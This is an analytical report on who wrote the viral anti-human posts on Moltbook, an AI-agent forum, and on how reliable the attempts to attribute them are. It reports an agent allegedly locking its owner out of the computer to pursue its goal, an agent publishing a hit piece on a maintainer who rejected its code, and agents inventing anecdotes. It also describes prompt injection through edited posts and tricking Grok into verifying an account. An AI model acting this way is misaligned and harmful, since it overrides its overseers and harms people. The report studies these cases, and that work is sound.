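There is good evidence that people used scripts on a large scale. *When Agents Talk* found bursts that peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute. Brach and colleagues saw 34,905 accounts post in the first 12 days. If all of them had posted once every half hour, they would have produced fewer than 1,200 posts a minute. But the bursts came from the two spam campaigns of 31 January, which were meant to gain upvotes.

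Scripts probably also wrote some of the comments under "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", one of the most upvoted posts on the site, though this doesn't show who wrote the post itself. BGR quotes two of these comments, "The unaccountable licorice harasses play" and "The aberrant osprey bleaches principal." A simple program that puts random words into a sentence template always produces sentences like these, and a language model rarely does unless someone asks it to.

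*Humans can post on Moltbook* goes further and estimates that people wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts, and 54 of the 93 that it flagged as power-seeking. It doesn't explain how it distinguished people's writing from a model's, so the figures are weak evidence. Even if they are right, power-seeking was less common in people's posts (roughly 8% of about 667) than in agents' posts (12% of about 333).

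A post sent this way is human-written, unless the person pasted in text they had asked a chatbot to write. In that case the post is human-prompted, although no agent was involved. Web servers commonly log the network address and program that each request came from. Moltbook may have such logs from January, but the public datasets don't include them.

The "overthrow humanity" demonstration probably used direct posting. If so, it is the only documented anti-human use of that method. There is no similar evidence for the manifesto by "evil" or the other viral posts.

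### Using other people's accounts through the exposed database

Until the night of 31 January, outsiders could also post from other people's accounts. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly discovered that Moltbook's database lacked the rules needed to restrict what visitors could read, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* broke the story that day. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, the exposed data included every agent's API key, the codes for claiming agents and the records of who owned each one. 404 Media confirmed that the keys were accessible and gave a demonstration with O'Reilly's permission.

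Gal Nagli of Wiz independently found the same hole. Wiz reported it to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and a first fix at 23:29 protected the keys. An hour later, Nagli found that outsiders could still rewrite any post. Moltbook blocked that at 00:44 on 1 February and closed the last gaps at 01:00.

People needed a stolen key to post as another person's agent, but they could rewrite an existing post without one. The rewritten post kept its original account name and votes.

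According to Wiz's report, Nagli tested write access with the same text, word for word, that replaced "A Message from Shellraiser", so Nagli almost certainly overwrote the post. Nagli could not restore the original because the fix had by then blocked write access. Wiz says Moltbook deleted the test text a few hours later, but it is still in the list saved around 4 February.

KingMolt's account was also open to takeover. Wiz uses its record, which shows 502,223 karma and 18 followers, as an example of the exposed data. The manifesto by "evil" and the posts by Shellraiser, KingMolt and Shipyard all went up before the first fix, so an outsider could in principle have sent any of them. "NUCLEAR WAR" appeared almost two days after the last fix. By then Moltbook had reset the agents' keys, during a shutdown that Li later used to study posting times, so a key copied from the database in January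 should no longer have worked.

There is no evidence that an outsider sent any of the January posts, and an outsider had little reason to steal an account to post the manifesto. New accounts were free, and Nagli told Huamani about directing an AI agent to register a million of them. Stealing an account made sense mainly if it already had an audience or if the thief wanted to embarrass its owner.

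Complex linked the leaked keys to Peter Girnus's claim on X to have written a viral Moltbook manifesto in 20 minutes. Complex offers no proof of the claim. The manifesto was about a platform that humans could not read, and it did not call for human extinction.

People with write access could also have steered agents without using their accounts. Agents read the feed before they post, so someone who added instructions to a popular post could have reached thousands of them at their next heartbeat. Wiz lists this as a risk but does not report that it happened.

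A post sent with a stolen key is normally written by a human other than the account's operator. The operator could show this only by showing that the post is missing from the agent's own records. An edited post is easier to detect if somebody saved the earlier version, as Riegler and Gautam did with the title of Shellraiser's message. If someone had added a sentence about exterminating humans to a little-read post, there might be no earlier copy to compare it with.

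### Claiming an account in a famous name

O'Reilly also obtained an account that seemed to belong to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. To verify an account, Moltbook required a code to be posted from the owner's X account, and Grok has an X account from which it answers users. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) describes how O'Reilly tricked Grok, in a conversation on X, into posting the code for an account that O'Reilly had named Grok-1. Moltbook then treated the account as verified. "Now I have control over the Grok account on Moltbook," O'Reilly said.

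The check worked as designed, since the code appeared on the right X account, but it could not establish that whoever controlled the account wanted the link. Readers would assume that Grok wrote anything O'Reilly posted as Grok-1. The trick only works with an X account that posts what strangers ask it to, so it is largely limited to chatbots.

Unlike the other routes, this one leaves a public trace outside the forum, because the code and the conversation that produced it remain on X unless someone deletes them. O'Reilly used Grok-1 as a demonstration, and there is no report of an anti-human post from it. None of the accounts behind the viral posts in the saved list used the name of a known chatbot.

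### What a post's text can reveal

O'Reilly had not investigated the most viral posts, but told Field of a suspicion that people had scripted or written some of them. O'Reilly said the share of such posts was "close to impossible to measure" because the text comes in through an API and nobody can tell what generated it. This is true if the post is the only evidence available.

Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, wrote that the conversations about exterminating humanity "appear to be largely fake". The article's evidence is that Moltbook did not distinguish AI from scripts and that outsiders could hijack accounts. This shows that faking was easy, but not how common it was. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in the same article that there is no definition of "an authentic AI". Without one, people could disagree about whether a post from an agent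 with a hostile SOUL.md was fake, even if they had the operator's complete records.

| Route | Kind of post | What the site checked | Trace left | Known anti-human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to one's own agent | Human-prompted, or human-written if dictated | API key | Operator's chat history, time of posting | Possibly the "overthrow humanity" demonstration; no viral post |
| Hostile SOUL.md | Persona-driven | API key | The file on the operator's computer, time of posting | None documented |
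| Direct posting with one's own key | Human-written, or human-prompted if a chatbot supplied the text | API key | Time of posting, perhaps server logs | Probably the "overthrow humanity" demonstration; no viral post |
| Posting with a stolen key | Usually human-written, by an outsider | API key | Post missing from the agent's own records | None documented |
| Editing a post through the database | Usually human-written, by an outsider | Nothing, until the fix | Earlier copies of the post | None; Nagli's test replaced Shellraiser's message with a harmless notice |
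| Account in a famous name | Any kind | Code on the X account, then API key | Post on X containing the code | None; Grok-1 was a demonstration |

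## Attempts to trace individual posts to their authors

Most people saw Moltbook's posts as screenshots on X. Tracing one by hand starts with finding the original on the forum, because anyone can fake a screenshot. If the original exists, its text, account name and time should match the screenshot. The next step is to identify the agent's owner through the X account that posted its verification code. That account may reveal an employer, a product or a token that would give the owner a reason to want the post written. The last step is to ask the owner what the agent had been told to do, and to get the chat history, the agent's session logs, and the current and earlier versions of SOUL.md to check the answer.

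Only the owner's answer and the records are direct evidence of who chose a message and who worded it. The people who investigated Moltbook's viral posts in early February generally identified only an owner and a motive. Much of the coverage then reported their findings as if they had shown who wrote the posts.

### Harlan Stewart's three screenshots

The best-known trace is by Harlan Stewart, who does communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and posted the results on X. According to 9to5Mac, two of them "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps", and the third was "a post that doesn't exist".

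Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, describes three screenshots in circulation. In one, an agent asked whether agents should create their own language to talk "without human oversight". In another, an agent asked why they communicated in English at all. In the third, an agent argued that bots needed private spaces. Brown says the missing post is the one that proposed private communication, apparently the "human oversight" screenshot. One of the posts with a commercial link was about agents creating their own language and came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs. That description fits the screenshot about English.

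Landymore had treated the most sinister of the three as a sign of plotting. If this matching is right, it is the only one without an original.

When the original of a screenshotted post can't be found, the screenshot may be forged, the post may have been deleted, or the search may have failed. Moltbook was hard to search in its first days. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kat Woods, who wants a pause in AI development, about a different post. Woods had seen it only as a screenshot and could not find the original, although the same agent's comments were all over the site. Brown is therefore more careful than Stewart and writes that the private-communication post "may have never existed". Forgery is still a likely explanation, since such a popular post would normally have left some comments or links behind.

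Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists two other forgeries that were circulating: a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details, and one about a test that agents had supposedly built to keep people out, which required 10,000 clicks in under a second. No agent was involved in a forged screenshot, so there are no operator instructions to investigate.

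An X user accused Stewart's institute of playing the posts down for the benefit of Anthropic, whose models ran many of the agents. Mowshowitz found the accusation bizarre, given how loudly the institute warns about AI. Stewart also told Field that scheming by AI "is a real thing that we should care about", but that Moltbook was a poor experiment for observing it because people could direct their agents with prompts. The conclusion in that interview, that some of the viral posts seemed to be written or at least directed by people, was milder than "fake" and leaves open whether those people supplied the words or only the subject.

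### What a commercial link proves

A link to a messaging app shows that the account's owner stood to gain from a post about private messaging. This makes it more likely that the owner asked for such a post, but doesn't prove it. The link is even weaker evidence that the owner typed the post.

Attribution is difficult because an agent's interests tend to follow its owner's. An agent that has spent days helping to build a messaging app has the app in its memory files and perhaps in the current session. If told to post about anything it likes, it may well choose agent messaging. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed a similar case in *After The First Weekend*. An agent named Otto was promoting a product connected with its owner's business, supposedly "autonomously". Alexander thought that at best this was an AI promoting a project it had worked on. Such a post would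 have a real commercial link but still be unprompted, at least in the sense that nobody requested it.

Mowshowitz quotes an X post whose author had tracked down the owner of an agent in one of the screenshots of the language posts. The X post reported that the owner "didn't prompt it to ask that question" and that the agent insisted it had only been looking for a more efficient language. This may be the same post that Stewart connected to an app, but neither account includes enough detail to be sure. If it is, the two findings could both be true, because a person can sell a messaging app and also own an agent that brings up messaging without being prompted. But an owner with something to sell also has a reason to deny prompting the agent, and no logs were provided to support the denial.

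Fortune (2026) distinguished the possibilities more clearly than most. It described the two marketing links and the missing post, then added that even without deliberate manipulation, many posts might reflect what users had told their bots to write.

### The post Andrej Karpathy shared

The post about private spaces became the most famous of the three because Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared it. He called what was happening on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" of recent times. In the post, an agent complained that whenever agents coordinated, they were performing for their humans and anyone else watching the feed. It asked for places where neither the server nor people could read what agents wrote to each other.

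MIT Technology Review later covered this post in an article that called Moltbook "AI theater", but the article's wording has since changed. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), published on 8 February, quotes the earlier version as reporting that the post was fake and "written by a human pretending to be a bot". The current version reports instead that someone placed the post to advertise an app, which is mainly a claim about why the post was there rather than who wrote it.

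There is good evidence connecting the post about end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message) to an app. An X account belonging to the agent eudaemon_0 replied to Karpathy, introduced itself as the agent that had written the post, and named its human as the X user calco_io. It also explained how the encryption in an app called ClaudeConnect worked. In the reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the account mentions 33,000 agents, which matches the count on Moltbook's homepage on 30 January. Alexander separately found that eudaemon_0's human user had made the messaging app that the agent preferred.

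None of this shows that a person composed the text, since Stewart's and Alexander's findings both concern the owner's business. The earlier wording would need evidence about the writing itself, such as a draft or an admission, and the coverage that repeats it offers none. eudaemon_0's reply suggests that the human was involved but may not have written the posts. It credits its rise to the top of the leaderboard to working with its human "every step of the way", and stresses that the human could read every post and message. That would fit a post the human prompted, or an unprompted one that the owner was happy with. The reply is weak evidence, since the owner could have typed it. Alexander interpreted the affair as "excessive AI loyalty", possibly with a human controlling the agent directly at times.

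Platformer wrote that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting "turned out to be fake". If that means someone invented the post, it is probably wrong, because an established account on the forum claimed to have written it and had been campaigning for the same idea there. That week, people used "fake" to describe forged pictures, posts typed by a person, and advertisements that a model may have worded.

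Others also broadened the finding as they repeated it. Business Today ran a headline saying that "viral posts" in general were human-written, and its article quoted Gaurav Sen, who runs an interview-training company, as writing that "the 'taking over humanity' posts were human-generated". NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* attributed the "most dramatic posts" on the site to people. The post at issue asked for encrypted messaging and didn't propose taking over anything. Neither page has evidence about who wrote the posts that did.

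Karpathy partly retreated in a later post, which Field quotes. He described much of the site's activity as garbage and said a lot of it was "explicitly prompted", but maintained that a network of so many capable agents was unprecedented.

### Peter Girnus and the 20-minute manifesto

Peter Girnus's claim to have written a manifesto in 20 minutes concerns the post that Karpathy shared. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* reports the claim directly after describing that post. Despite the word "manifesto", Girnus was not claiming to have written the "total purge" post by "evil".

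It is doubtful that Girnus's post on X is a confession to anything. Complex paraphrases the post without reproducing it, so its readers cannot judge the tone, which matters a great deal because Girnus, a security researcher, also writes satire. Schenk (2026), in *Satirical Post About Owning 'Eleven Properties In The Metaverse'*, checked a story that Girnus posted on 18 March and concluded that it was invented. Its narrator had lost a $1.2 million fortune in virtual real estate, including a beachfront villa bought for $214,000. The same account has carried first-person stories by a "Director of National Sentiment Alignment" at the coffee chain Tim Hortons and by a vice president at OpenAI. These stories usually present a corporate failure as a triumph, in the boastful style of LinkedIn, and Girnus has admitted that at least one earlier post was satire.

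Schenk doesn't discuss Moltbook, so the fact check can't settle whether this claim was also a joke. It does show that a first-person confession on that account is poor evidence by itself, and a short tale about a person fooling the AI industry with 20 minutes' work is very similar to the account's other jokes. The agent eudaemon_0 also claimed the post, named an owner and described an app that Alexander connected to that owner. If Girnus wrote the post, it is unclear why it appeared under another person's agent and fit that person's product so well.

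A leaked key would have made that possible, but Girnus would need to show something only the writer could have, such as a draft that predates the post. Until he does, the best explanation of the 20 minutes is that people repeated satire as fact.

### Alexander's checks on agents and their owners

Alexander was slower to reach verdicts. He asked whether the events in a post had happened, reasoning that if an agent complaining about a tedious cryptocurrency project is in fact working on one, the post has a real cause. In the first of his two Astral Codex Ten posts on Moltbook, he looked at an agent that commented in Indonesian. Its profile said it worked for a man named Ainun Najib and reminded his family to pray five times a day. Najib had tweeted that the agent had met another Indonesian's agent on the site and made an introduction. So the agent had a real owner and a real job, and the owner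 knew what it was doing.

A harder case was an agent called Emma, which told a story about helping its human the year before. The program that became OpenClaw had only come out at the very end of December, and other agents on the forum doubted the story. Emma replied that its human had described the episode on Reddit. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma. The episode had apparently happened, but with an earlier assistant, and Alexander couldn't work out how the new one "remembered" it. The owner may have suggested the post.

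Emma's story therefore passed the factual check but may still have been prompted by a human. Failing the check is also not evidence of a human author, since models readily invent stories. Mowshowitz quotes the owner of an agent running the model GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. The owner had not interacted with it at all, and guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were untrue.

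Alexander had better evidence about the site as a whole. Comments were arriving faster than people could have typed them, and at 3:30 in the morning several new submolts were appearing every minute. Alexander also sent their own agent to the forum, and its comments looked much like the rest. This makes it very likely that models wrote most of the text on Moltbook. It doesn't establish who wrote the viral posts, which were a tiny and unusual selection, and Alexander warned that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated".

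By the second blog post, Alexander suspected human help when an agent kept a project going for days. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many of the agents, could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person four hours, so Alexander expected such agents to start projects and then drop them, and most did. The best-known exception was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that had lasted three days. The owner of the agent that founded it, a user known as rk, said it had happened "while I slept". Alexander doubted this, but conceded that a standing instruction to keep working on the religion would have had the same effect as daily guidance. This test doesn't help with the extinction posts, because a model can write a 200-word manifesto in one go.

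Alexander also searched X for people who had revealed what they told their agents and found four cases. Most of the prompts were variations on "go viral" or "be crazy", and one asked for a provocative post. Because these four people chose to disclose their prompts, they are not a representative sample, but their prompts show that an operator can get a shocking post with very little instruction. An operator who asks only for a provocative post leaves the message to the model. If the result is a call for human extinction, the post falls between human-prompted and unprompted, and the operator could sincerely deny having asked for anti-human content.

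Among the owners of hostile agents, Waldemar gave the fullest account. Waldemar's agent used the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Woods's summary in *Welcome to Moltbook*, Waldemar told it to "save the environment", and it flooded the forum with long comments urging other agents to save water by being brief. When Waldemar tried to stop it, it supposedly locked Waldemar out of the computer and posted the justification "Planetary survival > Admin privileges". Waldemar's increasingly panicked messages appeared on X as this went on. A friend eventually unplugged the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, that it was running on.

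In this case the owner gave the prompt, a timeline and an explanation, but well-informed readers still disagreed about what had happened. Woods thought it looked real and asked Waldemar whether it was a hoax, but got no reply. Mowshowitz guessed that it had started as a joke and got out of hand. Alexander dismissed it as performance art, arguing that the agent had shown far more skill than any other on the site and that nobody gives an assistant such a prompt. Neither reason is conclusive. Access logs from the Raspberry Pi could have shown whether the agent had changed the passwords, but Waldemar's public account consisted of messages on X.

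### Why wording does not separate prompted from unprompted posts

Readers often tried to judge posts by how they sounded. Brown notes that the tone varied wildly from post to post, which some people took as a hint that not all of them came from machines. An Engadget reporter who read the top posts found that few could pass as human-written. Alexander half-jokingly suggested running the posts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

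If they are right, such impressions can help show whether a person or a model chose the words, but not whether a person asked for the post. The same model may write with the same habits in either case, and the request doesn't appear in the text. Stewart described the requested kind of post to Huamani as a "middle thing", in which AI does the writing but a person has guided the topic. A detector would label both kinds as AI, along with a manifesto that someone had requested from a chatbot and pasted in by hand.

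A post's subject is a slightly better clue to its author than its style, but only if the reader knows how often models raise that subject unprompted. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that operators request an extinction manifesto in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and always get one, and that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing one unprompted in each of the other sessions. About half of all manifestos would then be unprompted. Even if the manifestos read exactly the same, that share would rise to about nine in ten if the model's rate were 1 in 100, and fall to about one in ten if it were 1 in 10,000.

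Nobody has measured either rate on Moltbook. Mollick's point about science fiction in the training data suggests that the model's rate is not negligible. But calls to kill everyone are much rarer than tropes about consciousness or freedom, so this is weak evidence of who wrote any particular post.

Copying also makes it harder to tell who wrote a post. Field cites a working paper by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, which found that more than a third of Moltbook's messages were exact duplicates of viral templates. If agents repeat a striking line that a person wrote, they post a human's words without any human asking them to. A person can also paste in a line that a model came up with.

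Occasionally a post contains something that only one explanation fits. Alexander, for example, saw an agent discuss its prompt instead of carrying it out. Such a slip can reveal that someone requested the post, but its absence doesn't show that nobody did, because a competent model told to write a manifesto will write it without mentioning the instruction.

### What an operator's testimony can add

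The case of MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in an article, shows how much difference an operator's statement can make. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month and is maintained by volunteers. They had received so many poor contributions from AI tools that they required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each one. Shambaugh rejected the agent's code under this rule.

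Shambaugh's first account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (12 February 2026), described an agent "of unknown ownership" that had acted autonomously to shame a maintainer into accepting its code. The claim that it acted autonomously was an inference at that point. The public record showed the code, then the rejection, then the article, which made clear what had provoked the attack but not whether someone had told the agent to retaliate. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* accordingly wrote of an "alleged AI agent". As that headline indicates, Ars Technica withdrew its own coverage of the affair because it contained invented quotations, which is a good reason to check the original documents in cases like this.

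The operator later disclosed that several models worked in rotation, which outsiders could not have learned from the article. The rotation alone undermines any attempt to attribute the text to a known model by its style. An operator can also disclose what the personality file contained and whether they saw the article before it was published. Those two facts determine whether a hostile text was persona-driven, human-prompted or unprompted.

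Such testimony is hard to trust because an operator whose agent has defamed someone has a motive to describe a failed experiment rather than admit to ordering the attack, and an anonymous operator risks little by lying. On Moltbook, people often had reasons to mislead in either direction. An owner hoping to impress people with an independent agent would deny having prompted it, while a satirist or a sceptic might claim to have written something that a model produced. Alexander's doubts about rk and Waldemar, and the doubts about Girnus, come from the same problem. An account is more believable when it includes details that others can check, such as a personality file whose saved versions predate the post, or a session log whose times match the public record.

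In the Matplotlib case, an operator's story could also be compared with a dated public event, because the agent wrote its article in response to Shambaugh's rejection. The extinction posts on Moltbook weren't prompted by any particular event, so an operator's story about them can't be checked this way.

### The extinction posts

The "total purge" manifesto was a real post, unlike the forged screenshot that Stewart seems to have found. The saved list and the research archive both contain it. In *72 hours of AI civilization*, the blogger topherhunt also mentions a human extinction manifesto that had attracted organised counterarguments, and quotes an agent's comment that "we speedran human civilization and arrived at revolutionary manifestos on schedule".

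Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the "evil" account. If the owner activated it in the intended way, a post on X may once have linked them to it. Some of the people who examined the exposed database could presumably also have looked up the owner.

The manifesto doesn't mention an app or a token, so there is no commercial lead to follow either. Such leads were the best evidence of human involvement in the accounts Stewart traced. A person could still have prompted "evil" to write the post, since people also write shocking things online for fun or for attention.

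No operator has explained how the manifesto was written, so its authorship is unknown. The table covers the other posts that called for human extinction or AI rule, using the same steps.

| Post | Original | Owner | Possible commercial motive | Operator's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE ("evil") | Saved in full | Not identified | None in the text | None |
| A Message from Shellraiser | Overwritten; title and part of the text survive | Not identified | The account's own token | None |
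| We Did Not Come Here to Obey (Shipyard) | Archived | Not identified | A token advertised in the post | None |
| NUCLEAR WAR (Cybercassi) | Saved in full | Not identified | None reported | None |
| "Waiting for permission to end everything" | Known from press reports | Account not named | Unknown | None |
| 118 posts reading "No more humans" | Reported without account names | Not identified | Unknown | None |

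Shellraiser is the account most likely to have been directed by a human. Alexander was "sure the whole campaign was orchestrated by a human", pointing to the impossible number of upvotes and to the token, whose supposed market value had reached $4.35 million (a figure he didn't believe). His conclusion is reasonable for the decision to promote a coin, and probably for the votes, but it doesn't follow that a human worded the posts.

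The title of the "waiting for permission" post, as Duque quotes it, begins "I'm not friendly assistant", without the article "a". The large models behind most agents seldom make that kind of mistake, so a person may have written the title. A small model could also have produced it, as could a capable one imitating a sloppy writer. Without an account name, nobody can check whether the agent's other posts are written the same way.

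Security researchers' general statements don't fill these gaps. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reported Gal Nagli's argument that several widely shared screenshots did not result from autonomous behaviour, but he based this on the possibility that people could post directly. Nagli was more precise when he told Huamani that there was no way to verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

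None of the viral extinction posts has a documented author, human or machine. The only anti-human post with a known human source is the "overthrow humanity" demonstration by KookCapitalLLC, who publicised it on X.

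## What posting times reveal about human control

Moltbook displays the time of every post, so outsiders can study an account's timing even if its operator never comes forward. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* used these times to separate agents running on their own timers from agents that people were prompting. It concluded that the site's viral narratives, including those hostile to humanity, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The philosopher Lewis (2026) writes in *Autoreflection* that news outlets then reported that engagement farmers were behind many of the manifestos.

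Timing can help show whether a person or a program triggered an account's posts. It is much weaker evidence about the anti-human posts, because the conclusion about them depends on a rule Li added between two versions of the study.

### The coefficient of variation

An agent on a heartbeat visits the forum at fixed intervals, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A person may prompt an agent three times in one evening and then ignore it for two days. Li measured this difference with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts hourly with one that posts daily.

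If an account's posts are 4, 4.1, 3.9 and 4 hours apart, the mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours. The coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore about 0.02. If the gaps are 0.2, 7, 0.5 and 12.3 hours, the mean is 5 hours and the standard deviation is also about 5 hours, so the CoV is about 1.0.

An account that posts at perfectly regular intervals has a CoV of 0. One that posts at random moments, at a steady average rate, has a CoV of about 1 in the long run. Values well above 1 mean bursts of posts separated by long silences.

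The figure is rough with only a handful of gaps. Some statistical software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of gaps, which would give 1.16 for the second example.

### Li's data and classes

Li released two versions of the study. The first, released on 7 February, covers 91,792 posts by 22,020 accounts up to 5 February. The second, released on 12 February, covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. The percentages in the table are shares of the accounts with enough posts to classify.

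| Class | CoV | 7 February version (at least 3 posts) | 12 February version (at least 5 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 1,261 (16.2%) | 584 (5.9%) |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 808 (10.4%) | 926 (9.4%) |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,861 (36.7%) | 2,941 (29.9%) |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2,109 (27.0%) | 3,722 (37.8%) |
| Very irregular | Above 2.0 | 768 (9.8%) | 1,665 (16.9%) |
| All classified accounts | | 7,807 | 9,838 |

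Li treats accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. In the later version, 15.3% of the classified accounts are autonomous and 54.8% are human-influenced.

These labels imply more than the CoV can show. It is only suggestive evidence of what determined when an account posted, so it can't distinguish persona-driven posts from unprompted ones, or posts a human typed from posts a human asked the agent to write. It also describes the account as a whole, so it can't identify one post an operator requested among twenty the agent produced by itself.

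The human-influenced share was only 36.8% in the first version. Li attributes the rise to the longer period and to the decision to stop counting comments, which agents often write in reaction to something. The higher minimum number of posts probably contributed too. An account with three posts has only two gaps between them. The CoV of two gaps, calculated as in the examples above, can't exceed 1, so such an account could never have counted as irregular.

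The classifications were sensitive to these choices. Li counted 2,069 autonomous accounts in the first version's ten days of data, but only 629 for the same period in the second version.

### The verdict on anti-human posts

Li traced six viral themes, including machine consciousness, secret languages and hostility to humans. For each, Li used keywords to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked up the class of the account behind it. Li also compared how common each theme was before the site's security shutdown and after its restart.

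The first anti-human match was posted at 01:01 UTC on 30 January by an account whose CoV of 0.881 puts it in the "mixed" class. Anti-human content made up 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% after the restart, which Li calculates as a 7.22-fold fall.

In the first version, Li called a theme "likely human-seeded" only if the first account to post about it had a CoV above 1.0. Anti-human content would have remained "mixed" under that rule. The 12 February version also let a theme qualify if its share of posts fell by more than half. This change made anti-human content "likely human-seeded" and raised the number of themes showing strong signs of human origin from three of the six to four.

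Li had already reported a threefold fall for the anti-human posts in the first version, so the new criterion was not an independent test of them. The later abstract also overstates the result by attributing four of the six themes to accounts with irregular timing, although only three of the first posters had a CoV above 1.0.

Li also notes that 97.1% of the anti-human matches were top-level posts rather than replies deep in a thread, and takes this as a sign that people injected the theme. But the average across all six themes, including the site's own phrase "my human", was 91%. Agents also produce top-level posts when they start threads at a heartbeat.

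### Findings that changed within five days

| Finding | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human share of posts | Fell from 0.43% to 0.14% | Fell from 0.43% to 0.06% |
| Secret-language share of posts | Rose slightly | Fell 1.55-fold |
| Other signs of human involvement | More common among irregular accounts | No association with timing |
| Threads that drew more comments | Those by regular accounts (24.8 against 21.8 on average) | Those by irregular accounts (24.3 against 14.7) |

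The change in the third row weakens the method most. In the first version, the share of accounts whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among accounts with very regular timing to 28.5% among those with very irregular timing. Irregular accounts also scored higher on a measure of promotional and artificial-sounding content. Li presented this agreement as validation, writing that if the timing classes reflected only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

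In the second version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content scores had a statistically significant association with timing. Li now said the three measures captured separate aspects of human involvement and relied on the shutdown as the main validation.

The content result is partly excusable because Li states that scoring by a language model was unavailable for the larger dataset and that the later test used only simple text patterns. However, another passage of the same version reports that the model scored every post. The excuse doesn't apply to the result for the owners' profiles.

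Some figures also stayed the same when they should have changed. The CoV is 0.881 in both versions, although the second leaves out comments and covers five more days. Perhaps the account never commented and had stopped posting by 5 February, but Li may have carried the old number over. Both versions also report 158 topic clusters, the largest with 9,091 posts, even though the second dataset is about two and a half times as large.

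### What the first keyword match can show

The anti-human keywords were "anti-human", "humans are", "obsolete", "replace humanity" and "superior to humans". A post saying that humans are asleep would match, and so would a complaint about an obsolete software library. Li doesn't quote the first matching post or name the account that wrote it, so readers can't tell whether it was hostile. The account "evil" posted the "total purge" manifesto almost 23 hours after that first match. Li reports no CoV for "evil", Shellraiser or Cybercassi.

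The reported share, 0.43%, is surprisingly low for terms as ordinary as "humans are" and "obsolete" on a forum where agents so often wrote about "my human". The search that produced the figure may have been narrower than the published list.

The list also misses openly hostile text such as "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", Li's fuller wording for the batch of 118 identical posts. That wording shows that the batch was mainly a request to trade upvotes. All 118 came from accounts with very irregular timing, but this doesn't show whether a person or a script sent them, because a script that posts in a burst and then stops also produces a very high CoV.

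Li emphasises that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the six first posters could be classified. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847 to the fourth power), so this result could easily have occurred by chance.

The theme of machine consciousness shows how the method can go wrong. The first post to match the theme, on 28 January, was about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The account posted at irregular times, and Li thought the sophisticated content was consistent with "careful human composition", but language models often write essays like that.

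An agent called Dominus probably wrote the post. Lewis lists Dominus as the author of "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains". On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. Nobody types that fast, so software was posting for an account that Li's measure had placed on the human side. The operator may still have suggested the essay's subject, but the irregular timing is poor evidence of that.

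### Why an autonomous agent can look irregular

An agent could read the feed at a heartbeat and leave without posting, and this alone is enough to make the timing of its posts look mixed.

Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts at each visit with probability p, independently of what it did before. The average gap between posts is then 1/p intervals, and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p intervals. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

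CoV = √(1 − p)

The length of the interval cancels out, so the result is the same for a half-hour heartbeat and a four-hour one.

| Visits that end in a post | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Very regular |
| 90% | 0.32 | Regular |
| 75% | 0.50 | Boundary of regular and mixed |
| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 22% | 0.88 | Mixed |
| 10% | 0.95 | Mixed |

The account behind the first anti-human match had a CoV of 0.881, which fits an agent that posted on about 22% of its visits without human prompting. On a four-hour cycle, that would mean a post roughly every 18 hours. A person posting at irregular times could produce the same CoV, so it favours neither explanation.

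An agent counts as autonomous under this model only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its visits. Many agents probably posted less often than that. The archive that Brach and colleagues compiled contains more than nine comments for every post. Some of those comments are spam, but the ratio suggests that agents commented much more readily than they started threads.

Interruptions can push the long-run CoV above 1, which skipped visits can't do. For example, an agent on a half-hour timer might run on a laptop that its owner opens for two hours every evening. It would post five times, half an hour apart, and then not post again for 22 hours. Its CoV would be about 1.8, well inside the "irregular" class, even though its owner never asks for a post. Lewis lists other innocent causes, including replies triggered by a mention, retries after the site has limited an agent's requests, and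 an owner who has run out of paid model usage.

### What regular timing can establish

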